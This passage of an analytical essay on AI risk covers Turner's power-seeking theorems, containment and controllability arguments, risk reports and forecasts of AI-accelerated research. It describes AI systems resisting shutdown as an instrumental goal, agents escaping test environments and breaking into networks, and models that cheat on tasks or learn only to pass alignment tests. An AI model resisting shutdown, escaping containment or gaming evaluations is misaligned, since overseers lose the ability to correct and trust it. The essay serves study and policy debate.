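Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, turned instrumental convergence into mathematics. His model is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, the actions that lead from one to another, and a reward for being in each state. Suppose an agent can end up in one of four states. In one it is switched off, and in the other three it is still running. If the four rewards are random and come from the same distribution, each state is equally likely to have the highest reward, so the best policy avoids shutdown 75% of the time. With $n$ running states, the chance is

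$$\frac{n}{n+1}$$

which is 99% for $n = 99$.

Turner's theorem applies to any set of rewards, not just random ones, and is about the ways of reassigning them to the states. If the rewards are 1, 2, 3 and 4, there are 24 ways to assign them, and 18 give the 4 to a running state. In this sense, Turner proves that most reward functions have optimal policies that avoid shutdown, in a range of environments with the right symmetries.

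He measures an agent's power, roughly, by how well it could do on average across many possible goals. If each state's reward is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, an agent with one available state can expect a reward of 0.5. With 3 states it can expect 0.75, with 9 it can expect 0.9, and with 99 it can expect 0.99. Going from 1 state to 3 adds 0.25, but going from 9 to 99 adds only 0.09. In this toy case, an agent has a good reason to avoid being switched off and a much weaker reason to take over everything. The reason to take over would not weaken in this way if the reward kept growing with resources, as it would for a company told to maximise profit.

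The original theorems assume an optimal policy in a finite environment that the agent can observe completely, but no trained system is optimal in a world as complicated as ours. Turner later extended the result to decision-making procedures that are "retargetable", meaning that changing their settings can direct them towards different outcomes. Many training methods fit this description, so optimality isn't essential. The result also requires an agent that cares about the long run, because one that cares only about the next few seconds may have no reason to prevent a shutdown tomorrow.

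A more serious weakness is that the argument counts reward functions, which developers don't pick at random. Even if most reward functions favor resisting shutdown, that is no evidence that developers will fail to choose one that doesn't. In the example with four states, 6 of the 24 assignments make shutdown the best outcome, and a developer could aim for one of those whenever people ask the agent to stop. The theorem shows that shutdown resistance is common among goals, but not how often training will produce such a goal. That depends on the third step, in which objectives are imperfect and judges may not notice the flaws.

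The 75% figure can also be misleading, because an agent that moved at random would end up in a running state just as often. The danger comes from that figure combined with skill. A skilled agent with a goal will look for another path to a running state if someone blocks the first, whereas a random agent may end up switched off.

Turner also tested a partial remedy called attainable utility preservation. The agent is rewarded for doing its task but penalized for changing its ability to do a range of other tasks. A factory robot trained this way would avoid breaking expensive equipment even if nobody had told it to, since the damage would change what it could do later. The penalty also discourages an agent from gaining power that its task doesn't need. The method worked in simple grid worlds and in more complex simulated environments, but Turner doesn't present it as a reliable way to stop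 power-seeking.

These formal results leave much to judgement. Turner estimated a roughly 70% chance that unaligned AI will wipe out humanity within fifty years. In the same month, Carlsmith raised his own estimate to more than 10%.

### Is containment impossible?

Some researchers think the last step, that people can't stop such a system, can be proved mathematically. In *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues define containment as blocking a program whenever there is reason to predict that it will harm people, and otherwise letting it run. They prove that no procedure can do this for every program.

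No procedure can always determine whether a program would harm people. If one could, we could also use it to determine whether any program $T$ eventually finishes. We would write a new program that first runs $T$ in isolation and then, if $T$ finishes, does something harmful. The new program would do harm only if $T$ finishes, so checking it for harm would reveal whether $T$ finishes. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine this for all programs.

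The proof is correct, but engineers don't need a procedure that is right about every possible program. They can use one that leaves some programs undecided, and refuse to run those. The Linux operating system already does this for small programs that users want to load into its core. It rejects a program unless a checker can establish that the program will finish and use only permitted memory. This rule excludes some harmless programs, but a programmer can usually rewrite them to pass.

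People can also settle particular cases of a problem that has no general solution. Alfonseca and colleagues give the example of busy beavers, tiny programs that write as many symbols as possible before stopping. The best one known with five internal states writes 4,098 symbols in 47,176,870 steps. When their paper came out, there were still about 40 five-state programs that nobody had proved would run forever. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled every remaining case with a computer-checked proof.

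The theorem also applies just as much to the programs on a phone, so it has little to do with superintelligence. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that people run billions of programs without any formal guarantee of safety.

They anticipate the objection that people could refuse to run unverified programs, and answer that a superintelligence limited to verifiable programs would be useless, because problems such as epidemics and climate change require general programs that take in the state of the whole world. I think this overstates what the theorem shows but points to a real difficulty. Nobody can write "harms people" as a precise condition, and nobody can yet verify what a large neural network will do in every situation. AI companies could contain their systems by refusing to run anything they couldn't verify, but they would have to withdraw all of today's leading models, and they have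 chosen not to.

### Is a smarter agent unpredictable?

Yampolskiy (2020) argues in *On Controllability of AI* that people can't fully control advanced AI. One of his reasons is that nobody can predict exactly what a more intelligent agent will do, since anyone who could foresee all its choices could choose just as well. In chess, for example, a spectator who could always predict Stockfish's next move could play as well as Stockfish.

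But the spectator can still predict that Stockfish will beat any human opponent. Predicting a result can be much easier than predicting the steps that lead to it. Predicting the result helps people only if they know the system's goal and share it. If a very capable system has the wrong goal, confidence that it will succeed is a reason for alarm.

Chess also shows that people can predict what a system won't do. However strong an engine is, it will never move a bishop sideways in an official game, because the software running the game rejects illegal moves. Similarly, an agent with no access to a bank account can't make payments from it, as long as the restriction holds. People can rely on limits like this without understanding the agent's reasoning.

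Yampolskiy also distinguishes several types of control. Suppose a passenger tells a self-driving car, "Please stop the car!" A car that obeys literally might stop in the middle of a motorway. A more sensible one would pull over at the first safe place, and one that inferred the passenger needed a toilet might drive on to a rest stop. A car with complete discretion might choose the destination itself. More discretion makes a better result possible but gives the passenger less say.

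He accepts that people can verify and fully control something as simple as a tic-tac-toe program. But he focuses on the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, and says that partial safety isn't enough when humanity's survival is at stake. Small risks do add up, but partial safety can still be very valuable, even if perfect safety is impossible. If each of 1,000 systems independently had a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be about 63%. Reducing each system's risk to 0.001% would cut the total to about 1%.

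### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor, who predicted in *AI as Normal Technology* that AI would not greatly outperform trained people at forecasting or persuasion, object to the last step on different grounds. They distinguish capability from power, the ability to change the world. A brilliant accountant can't empty a company's bank account if the bank requires a second signature. They think society should focus on keeping capable systems from gaining too much power, and that it already has many ways to do so.

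Several methods of controlling AI systems come from computer security and other industries where failures are dangerous. Operators can give each program only the permissions it needs, keep records of what it does, and install circuit breakers that stop it when something unusual happens. They can also require a system to do minor jobs reliably before giving it important ones. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a machine so literal that it would destroy the world to make paperclips would fail at ordinary errands long before anyone put it in charge of a factory. This is a good answer to Minsky's example, but it is less convincing for a system that behaves well on minor jobs and differently when more is at stake.

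The distinction between capability and power works best for skills that don't provide access. A system that predicts protein shapes better than any person gains no control over a laboratory. Hacking and persuasion are different because they can give a system access that nobody granted. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the AI Security Institute's hardest test network in every completed run. Although the network had no active defenders, the result makes it harder to assume that software restrictions will hold. Such restrictions have already failed during testing. OpenAI has disclosed that its agents left a test environment and got into outside systems, and Anthropic disclosed the same about its own agents in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

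Defenders can use the same models to find and repair weaknesses first, and some limits don't depend on software. For example, a bank that requires an in-person visit is hard to hack. But every limit of this kind takes time or money, so Branwen's point about competition also applies. A company that keeps requiring a second signature may lose business to one that stops, unless a law or an insurer requires both to keep it. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that capability doesn't automatically become power. Their argument shows that institutions can prevent loss of control, but it doesn't show that they will.

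### What protects people from current models

Anthropic applied this type of argument to its own systems in its *Risk Report* (August 2026). It concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning goals or behaviour that differ from what the developer intends, was low. Anthropic argued that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that severe misalignment across all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. If such misalignment did exist, Anthropic thought its safeguards only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. It had previously rated the risk "very low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

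In October, METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, published an assessment of this argument, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication but removed nothing.

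In terms of the five steps, Jurkovic and colleagues were reassured mostly because Anthropic's models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They were much less confident that the models' goals matched what people want. A chess program will stay harmless however good it gets at chess, because it will still deal only with the board. Anthropic's models have no such guarantee, and the main reason for thinking them safe gets weaker as they become more capable.

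Better evidence about a system's goals could make up for this, but it is hard to get. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that no settled methods exist for measuring whether a powerful system might try to undermine human control. Companies publish results on alignment tests, but training may have taught the models only to do well on those tests.

Capability is also hard to judge. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), written with much greater access to the company's data, examined the danger of AI taking over AI research. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of July 15 was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

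## Whether to treat this as a near-term concern

If people are safe from today's models mainly because the models aren't capable enough, it matters how fast the models are improving. But when to start preparing for broadly superhuman systems depends on how long the preparation takes, as well as on when the systems are likely to arrive. Suppose engineers expect a dam to fail in about 20 years, and a new one takes 15 years to build. The town must start building within five years, or sooner if it wants protection against an early failure. If a new dam took six months, the town could wait until it saw cracks.

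### The older case for waiting

In 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese company Baidu, said he didn't work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't worry about overpopulation on Mars. He thought the problem was too far away, and that anyone planning housing for a crowded Mars today would know too little about life there to do it well. He also thought such fears distracted people from nearer problems, such as lost jobs.

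His point about knowing too little was a good one at the time, because someone designing safeguards in 2015 couldn't have known that the leading systems of 2026 would be language models. That point is much weaker now that researchers can study real systems that cheat on tasks and break out of test environments. His point about distraction still stands, because attention and money are limited.

In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), the AI researcher Toby Walsh argued against a narrower idea, that a machine able to redesign itself would improve exponentially and soon far surpass people. He still expected superhuman AI in 30 or 40 years and wanted society to start planning at once.

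One of Walsh's main arguments was that being good at a task doesn't make a system good at improving itself. Deep learning had made computers much better at recognising speech, but speech recognisers had done nothing to improve deep learning. This argument is now out of date. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) cites Anthropic's report that Claude "leads" more than 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% six months earlier.

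Walsh's argument from diminishing returns has lasted better. If a system starts with an ability of 1, its first improvement adds a half, and each later one adds half as much as the one before, its ability approaches

$$1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac14 + \tfrac18 + \dots = 2$$

and never passes it, however many times it improves itself. But the limit depends on how quickly the gains shrink. If each improvement were 90% as large as the one before, the total would approach 6. Even a limit of 2 might be high enough to cause trouble if the system started at the level of the best human researchers.

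### How forecasters have done

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026), who writes about AI and careers, compared 18 months of AI progress with forecasts from various groups and his own. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it.

| Question | Forecast | What happened |
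|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, by the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, by the end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help by the end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
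| First major unsolved mathematics problem solved by AI | about 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | 2026 |
| Large effects on employment and economic output by now | none (most forecasters) | none |

(The task lengths are the times skilled people need for the same work.)

The boldest predictions, by contrast, have tended to overestimate progress. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), from the small website AI Forecast Ledger, had settled five prominent predictions by August, and four had failed. The failures included Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and a prediction that radiologists would be obsolete. The site selects the most attention-grabbing claims, so its sample probably contains more exaggeration than a panel of forecasters' predictions would.

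*AI 2027*, a well-known scenario published in April 2025, predicted faster progress than has occurred. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, estimated in February in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of its pace. They raised this to about 75% in July. Progress has still been closer to this scenario, one of the most aggressive detailed forecasts, than to what most experts expected.

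This record is a reason to distrust anyone who confidently says that superhuman AI is decades away. It is weaker evidence that today's forecasts also underestimate the pace of progress. Todd explains that progress sped up in 2024 and that in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. If many people made the same mistake, their misses together are little more evidence than a single miss. Todd says he had corrected this mistake by the end of 2025, and his later forecasts were more accurate.

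### AI that improves AI

Progress could speed up much more if AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help even more with the next ones. The mathematician I. J. Good described this loop in 1965 and called it an intelligence explosion.

The best public evidence that the loop has started is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over 11 weeks, a small team studied the company's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises the findings. Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and AI assistance accounted for roughly 80% of the current acceleration. The estimated speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the team analysed the benchmarks, and it fell to 1.4 times when they included other companies' models.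 Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning.

A doubling of progress implies a much larger speed-up for researchers, as Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains. Capability grows through more computing power for training and through better software. Suppose each had contributed half of the growth. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, software has to improve three times as fast to double the total:

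$$0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 3 = 2$$

Better software in turn requires both researchers' labour $L$ and computing power for experiments $C$. If the two matter equally, then

$$\text{speed of software progress} \propto \sqrt{L \times C}$$

With the same computers, researchers would have to work nine times as fast to triple software progress. Allowing for uncertainty in the first step, Cotra estimates four to nine times. She raises her guess to about ten because researchers find the easy ideas first, so keeping the same pace takes more and more work. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about twelve times.

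These figures are startling, but they also show how the loop could stall. If making researchers nine times as fast only doubles overall progress, quadrupling it would require software to improve seven times as fast and researchers to work 49 times as fast. The shortage of computers for experiments would increasingly hold the researchers back.

### Getting more out of the same computers

A system that chose better experiments could ease this shortage by reaching the same results with less computing time. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured this skill on eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model being tested decided which experiments to run and what to conclude from them, while a separate coding agent, the same in every run, carried them out. Each attempt had up to 40 hours on one powerful processor. The researchers recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each task, and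 compared the models with the best human attempt on each.

Claude Opus 5.5 used computing time 2.3 times as efficiently as those best attempts, with a confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for a human expert. Among the leading models, efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025, and every 14 months before then.

The models reached good results faster, but improvement in the quality of their best results did not speed up in the same way. Quality doubled about every 14.6 months throughout the period. The tasks also suited AI, because the program could score most attempts in under ten minutes. When the researchers withheld the scoring method on four tasks, the efficiency of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54 of the human baseline. Four tasks are too few to be sure of the size of that drop, and the human experts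 had not attempted the harder version.

Jaffe and Sherburn also had a language model classify 540 of the models' final submissions to look for original ideas, and none contained a component that was new to the research literature. The human experts' submissions contained no inventions either. Of these, 92% were standard methods or combinations of published ones, and the other 8% modified an existing method. The usual reading is that AI can tune and combine existing methods but can't invent new ones, but a week of work on one processor may be a poor setting for invention.

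### Where the loop could stall

Computing power is only one possible bottleneck. Ramez Naam, a computer scientist and novelist, has long argued that designing a mind twice as intelligent is probably more than twice as hard. The self-improvement loop would speed up only if the extra help from each generation of AI outweighed this added difficulty.

Suppose the first new generation takes 12 months to build, and each generation then doubles the speed of research. If each generation takes 1.5 times as much work as the last, the second will take 9 months, the third just under 7, and the fourth about 5. If each takes 2.5 times as much work, they will take 15, 19 and 23 months. All four generations take less than three years in the first case and almost six in the second. AI does most of the work in both cases, so knowing that AI writes a company's code isn't enough to tell which is happening.

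In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, the AI researcher Lambert (2026) expects something like the second case. He thinks that within a few years models will become superhuman at the engineering needed to run large numbers of processors. He thinks this will make experiments much easier, but he doesn't expect it to make the models very different in nature. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) accepts another limit: models still lack basic abilities to learn on the job, which makes them less productive than their test scores suggest.

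Patel nevertheless expects superintelligence by 2030, because he thinks AI research resembles the mathematics that models are already good at. Mathematicians want to understand why a theorem is true, but AI companies mostly care whether a new training method works, and they can find out by trying it. The argument is persuasive for small experiments, which give quick answers, but less so for methods that can only be tested in expensive, months-long training runs.

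Google DeepMind's experience is evidence that the loop in which AI speeds up AI research isn't yet strong everywhere. Its safety report for *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although AI had automated some parts of the work. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), AI wrote most of the production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Google's internal measure of capability had risen at a steady rate.

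The following month, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said that AI that helps build its successors was a major factor in the lab's recent gains, as The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Both statements could be true if AI does much of the work people used to do without speeding up the whole process. The earlier report deserves more weight because it describes a measurement, while Kavukcuoglu was speaking in an interview about how quickly the company was releasing models. Google and Anthropic may also differ in how they use AI and measure progress, so it is risky to treat either as typical.

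### Slow adoption

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor give another reason to expect more time. A technology changes society only after companies turn it into useful products and people reorganise their work around it. Factories gained little from electricity for decades because owners at first just replaced steam engines with electric motors. The large gains came after they redesigned whole buildings and production lines. Hospitals, banks and courts have even more reason to move slowly, since their mistakes can ruin lives.

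Todd's findings fit this argument well. AI has beaten forecasts on tests and revenue, but it hasn't yet had large effects on employment or total economic output. People used it for only about one work task in eighteen at the end of 2025.

But slow adoption protects people from some dangers more than from others. A hospital that hasn't installed an AI system won't have its decisions taken over by one, but an AI system can still break into its computers. AI companies also adopt their own systems very quickly. Patel reports that in a single summer, the heaviest 10% of users among OpenAI's researchers went from about $1,000 of coding-agent use a day to more than $7,000 a day. The feedback loop requires only a few companies to reorganise their work, and they have been doing so for months.

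Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, defends a more cautious view that he calls responsible scepticism. Responsible sceptics accept that AI is improving quickly and that machines could in principle do anything human minds can, but they doubt that within a few years AI will automate its own development, become superhuman at virtually everything and transform the world. Williams starts by observing that very dramatic predictions rarely come true, so they need unusually strong evidence.

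This is a sensible starting point, but people should revise it in light of evidence. Williams notes that in 2022 a group of superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of earning a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and that AI earned one in July 2025. He concludes that the best sceptical arguments concern speed and scale, and that none of them is decisive. Sceptics therefore have to plan for the possibility that they are wrong.

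### What forecasters expect now

Patel recorded a discussion in November 2026 between two researchers who disagree about speed, published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the writers of *AI 2027*, puts the chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 at over 50%. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, puts it at around 20%. (In the conversation itself, Erdil gave 10–20% over the next three years.)

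Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree mainly about the feedback loop. Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI will fully automate AI research in 2027, and that progress will probably then accelerate a lot. Erdil doubts that AI could keep finding enough improvements with a fixed supply of computers and data. His median date for full automation of work is 2040.

Both men have moved towards earlier dates. As recently as February, Kokotajlo's median estimate for the full automation of coding was 2029. Patel's earlier interview with Erdil and a colleague had a chapter called "AGI will take another 3 decades".

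Other forecasts are hard to compare because they describe different events. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training AI on human feedback, gives a one-in-three chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government will exist within a year if nobody slows down. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, reports that Christiano also sees a 50% chance of disaster if companies press ahead as fast as they can. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, gives a 50% chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028, a standard an AI could meet without being better than the best experts, according to 凤凰网's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026).

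Christiano knows the subject unusually well and recently joined OpenAI's board, but his estimate is a judgement about events with no precedent. Nobody can check a one-in-three forecast from a single outcome, so it makes more sense to ask whether a decision would be the same under both his forecast and Erdil's.

### When an early start pays

A rough calculation shows why Kokotajlo and Erdil agree that society needs a serious plan, even though one thinks the event is more than twice as likely as the other does.

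Suppose adequate safeguards, such as secure storage for models and better ways to supervise them, take two years to put in place. If work starts now, they will be ready at the end of 2028. If it starts in two years, they will be ready at the end of 2030. The added risk from waiting depends on how likely superhuman AI is to arrive between those dates.

For Erdil, take 20% by the end of 2028 and 50% by the end of 2040, with the chance rising evenly in between. (This treats full automation as the same event as AI better than any expert, which is only roughly right.) For Kokotajlo, take 50% by the end of 2028, and assume that half of the remaining chance goes in every two years after that. Suppose also that:

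- if the AI arrives before the safeguards, people lose control of it 10% of the time
- safeguards would cut that risk in half
- losing control would be as bad as losing $100 trillion, somewhat less than the world produces in a year

The 10% figure is close to what Carlsmith's 2021 estimates imply if the world can build such systems. The $100 trillion figure is very low if losing control could mean human extinction.

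| | Erdil | Kokotajlo |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of arrival by the end of 2028 | 20% | 50% |
| Chance of arrival by the end of 2030 | 25% | 75% |
| Added chance of being unready if work starts two years late | 5 points | 25 points |
| Value of starting now instead of in two years | $250 billion | $1.25 trillion |
| Value of also pausing AI until the safeguards are ready | $1 trillion | $2.5 trillion |

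For example, Erdil's $250 billion is 5% × 10% × 50% × $100 trillion.

If safety research and better security cost $10 billion a year, starting two years early costs $20 billion. That is a good investment under either forecast. With Erdil's numbers, the spending would break even at a 0.8% chance of losing control. People can therefore support starting this work now without expecting superhuman AI soon.

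A two-year pause would cost about $2 trillion if it reduced world output by 1% each year. On these numbers, a pause is worth it under Kokotajlo's forecast but not under Erdil's, and Erdil does think it is too early to pause. But this assumes a 10% chance of losing control. At 25%, a pause would be worth it even with Erdil's dates, and at 5% it wouldn't be worth it even with Kokotajlo's. The decision therefore depends as much on whether superhuman skill leads to loss of control as on when that skill arrives.

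Some options fall between research and a pause. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed slowing the release of the most advanced models without stopping their development, an idea Legg said was worth considering. This would be less disruptive than a pause, but it would not address a dangerous system that a company used only internally. Christiano wants companies to stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. He fears that otherwise China could steal a superintelligence during an intelligence explosion, and the companies could then no longer risk slowing down.

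### How long preparation takes

The calculation assumed that safeguards would take two years, which may be optimistic. If they take ten, work started now would finish at the end of 2036, and the chance that AI had arrived by then would be 40% on Erdil's numbers and 97% on Kokotajlo's. Waiting another two years to start would raise that chance by 5 percentage points on Erdil's numbers. It would add less than 2 points on Kokotajlo's, because on his forecast the safeguards would almost certainly come too late either way. Someone who expects AI to arrive very soon and safeguards to take very long therefore gains little from an early start alone. They would have to slow AI down or settle for quicker, less complete protection.

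If safeguards took only six months, waiting for a clear warning might be reasonable, as long as the warning came early enough. In February, Kokotajlo expected about one year between the full automation of coding and superintelligence, while his co-writer Eli Lifland expected about two. If companies began a two-year safeguards programme only once AI had fully automated coding, it would finish a year late on Kokotajlo's estimate and just in time on Lifland's.

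A warning is also useful only if people agree that it has arrived. Anthropic recently told investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatically faster progress due to AI, and Cotra reads METR's findings as showing that the company already has. If experts can disagree about whether a company has met its own threshold, it would be unwise to count on a clear signal later.

### The best reason to wait

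The strongest reason to wait is that later work may be much more effective. Researchers will have more advanced systems to study and more capable AI to help them. Cotra thinks AI may already have made Anthropic's researchers ten times as fast. If it does the same for safety researchers in 2028, they could repeat two years of today's work in about ten weeks. Early rules might also target the wrong kind of system and be hard to repeal, and money spent on them couldn't go to people AI is harming now.

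This argument applies best to research that AI can speed up and whose results people can check. It also depends on the AI assistants being trustworthy, which is part of what the research is meant to test. And if AI speeds up all research equally, AI itself will advance just as fast during those ten weeks of safety work.

Other preparations depend much less on research speed. Legislators have to negotiate a law, inspectors need training, and governments that distrust each other need time to agree on a treaty. Kokotajlo and Erdil agree that the United States should stop antagonising China if superintelligence is going to require a global treaty. AI might draft such a treaty quickly, but it can't quickly make the two governments trust each other. The case for starting early is strongest for these slow tasks, while some technical research can reasonably wait for better tools.
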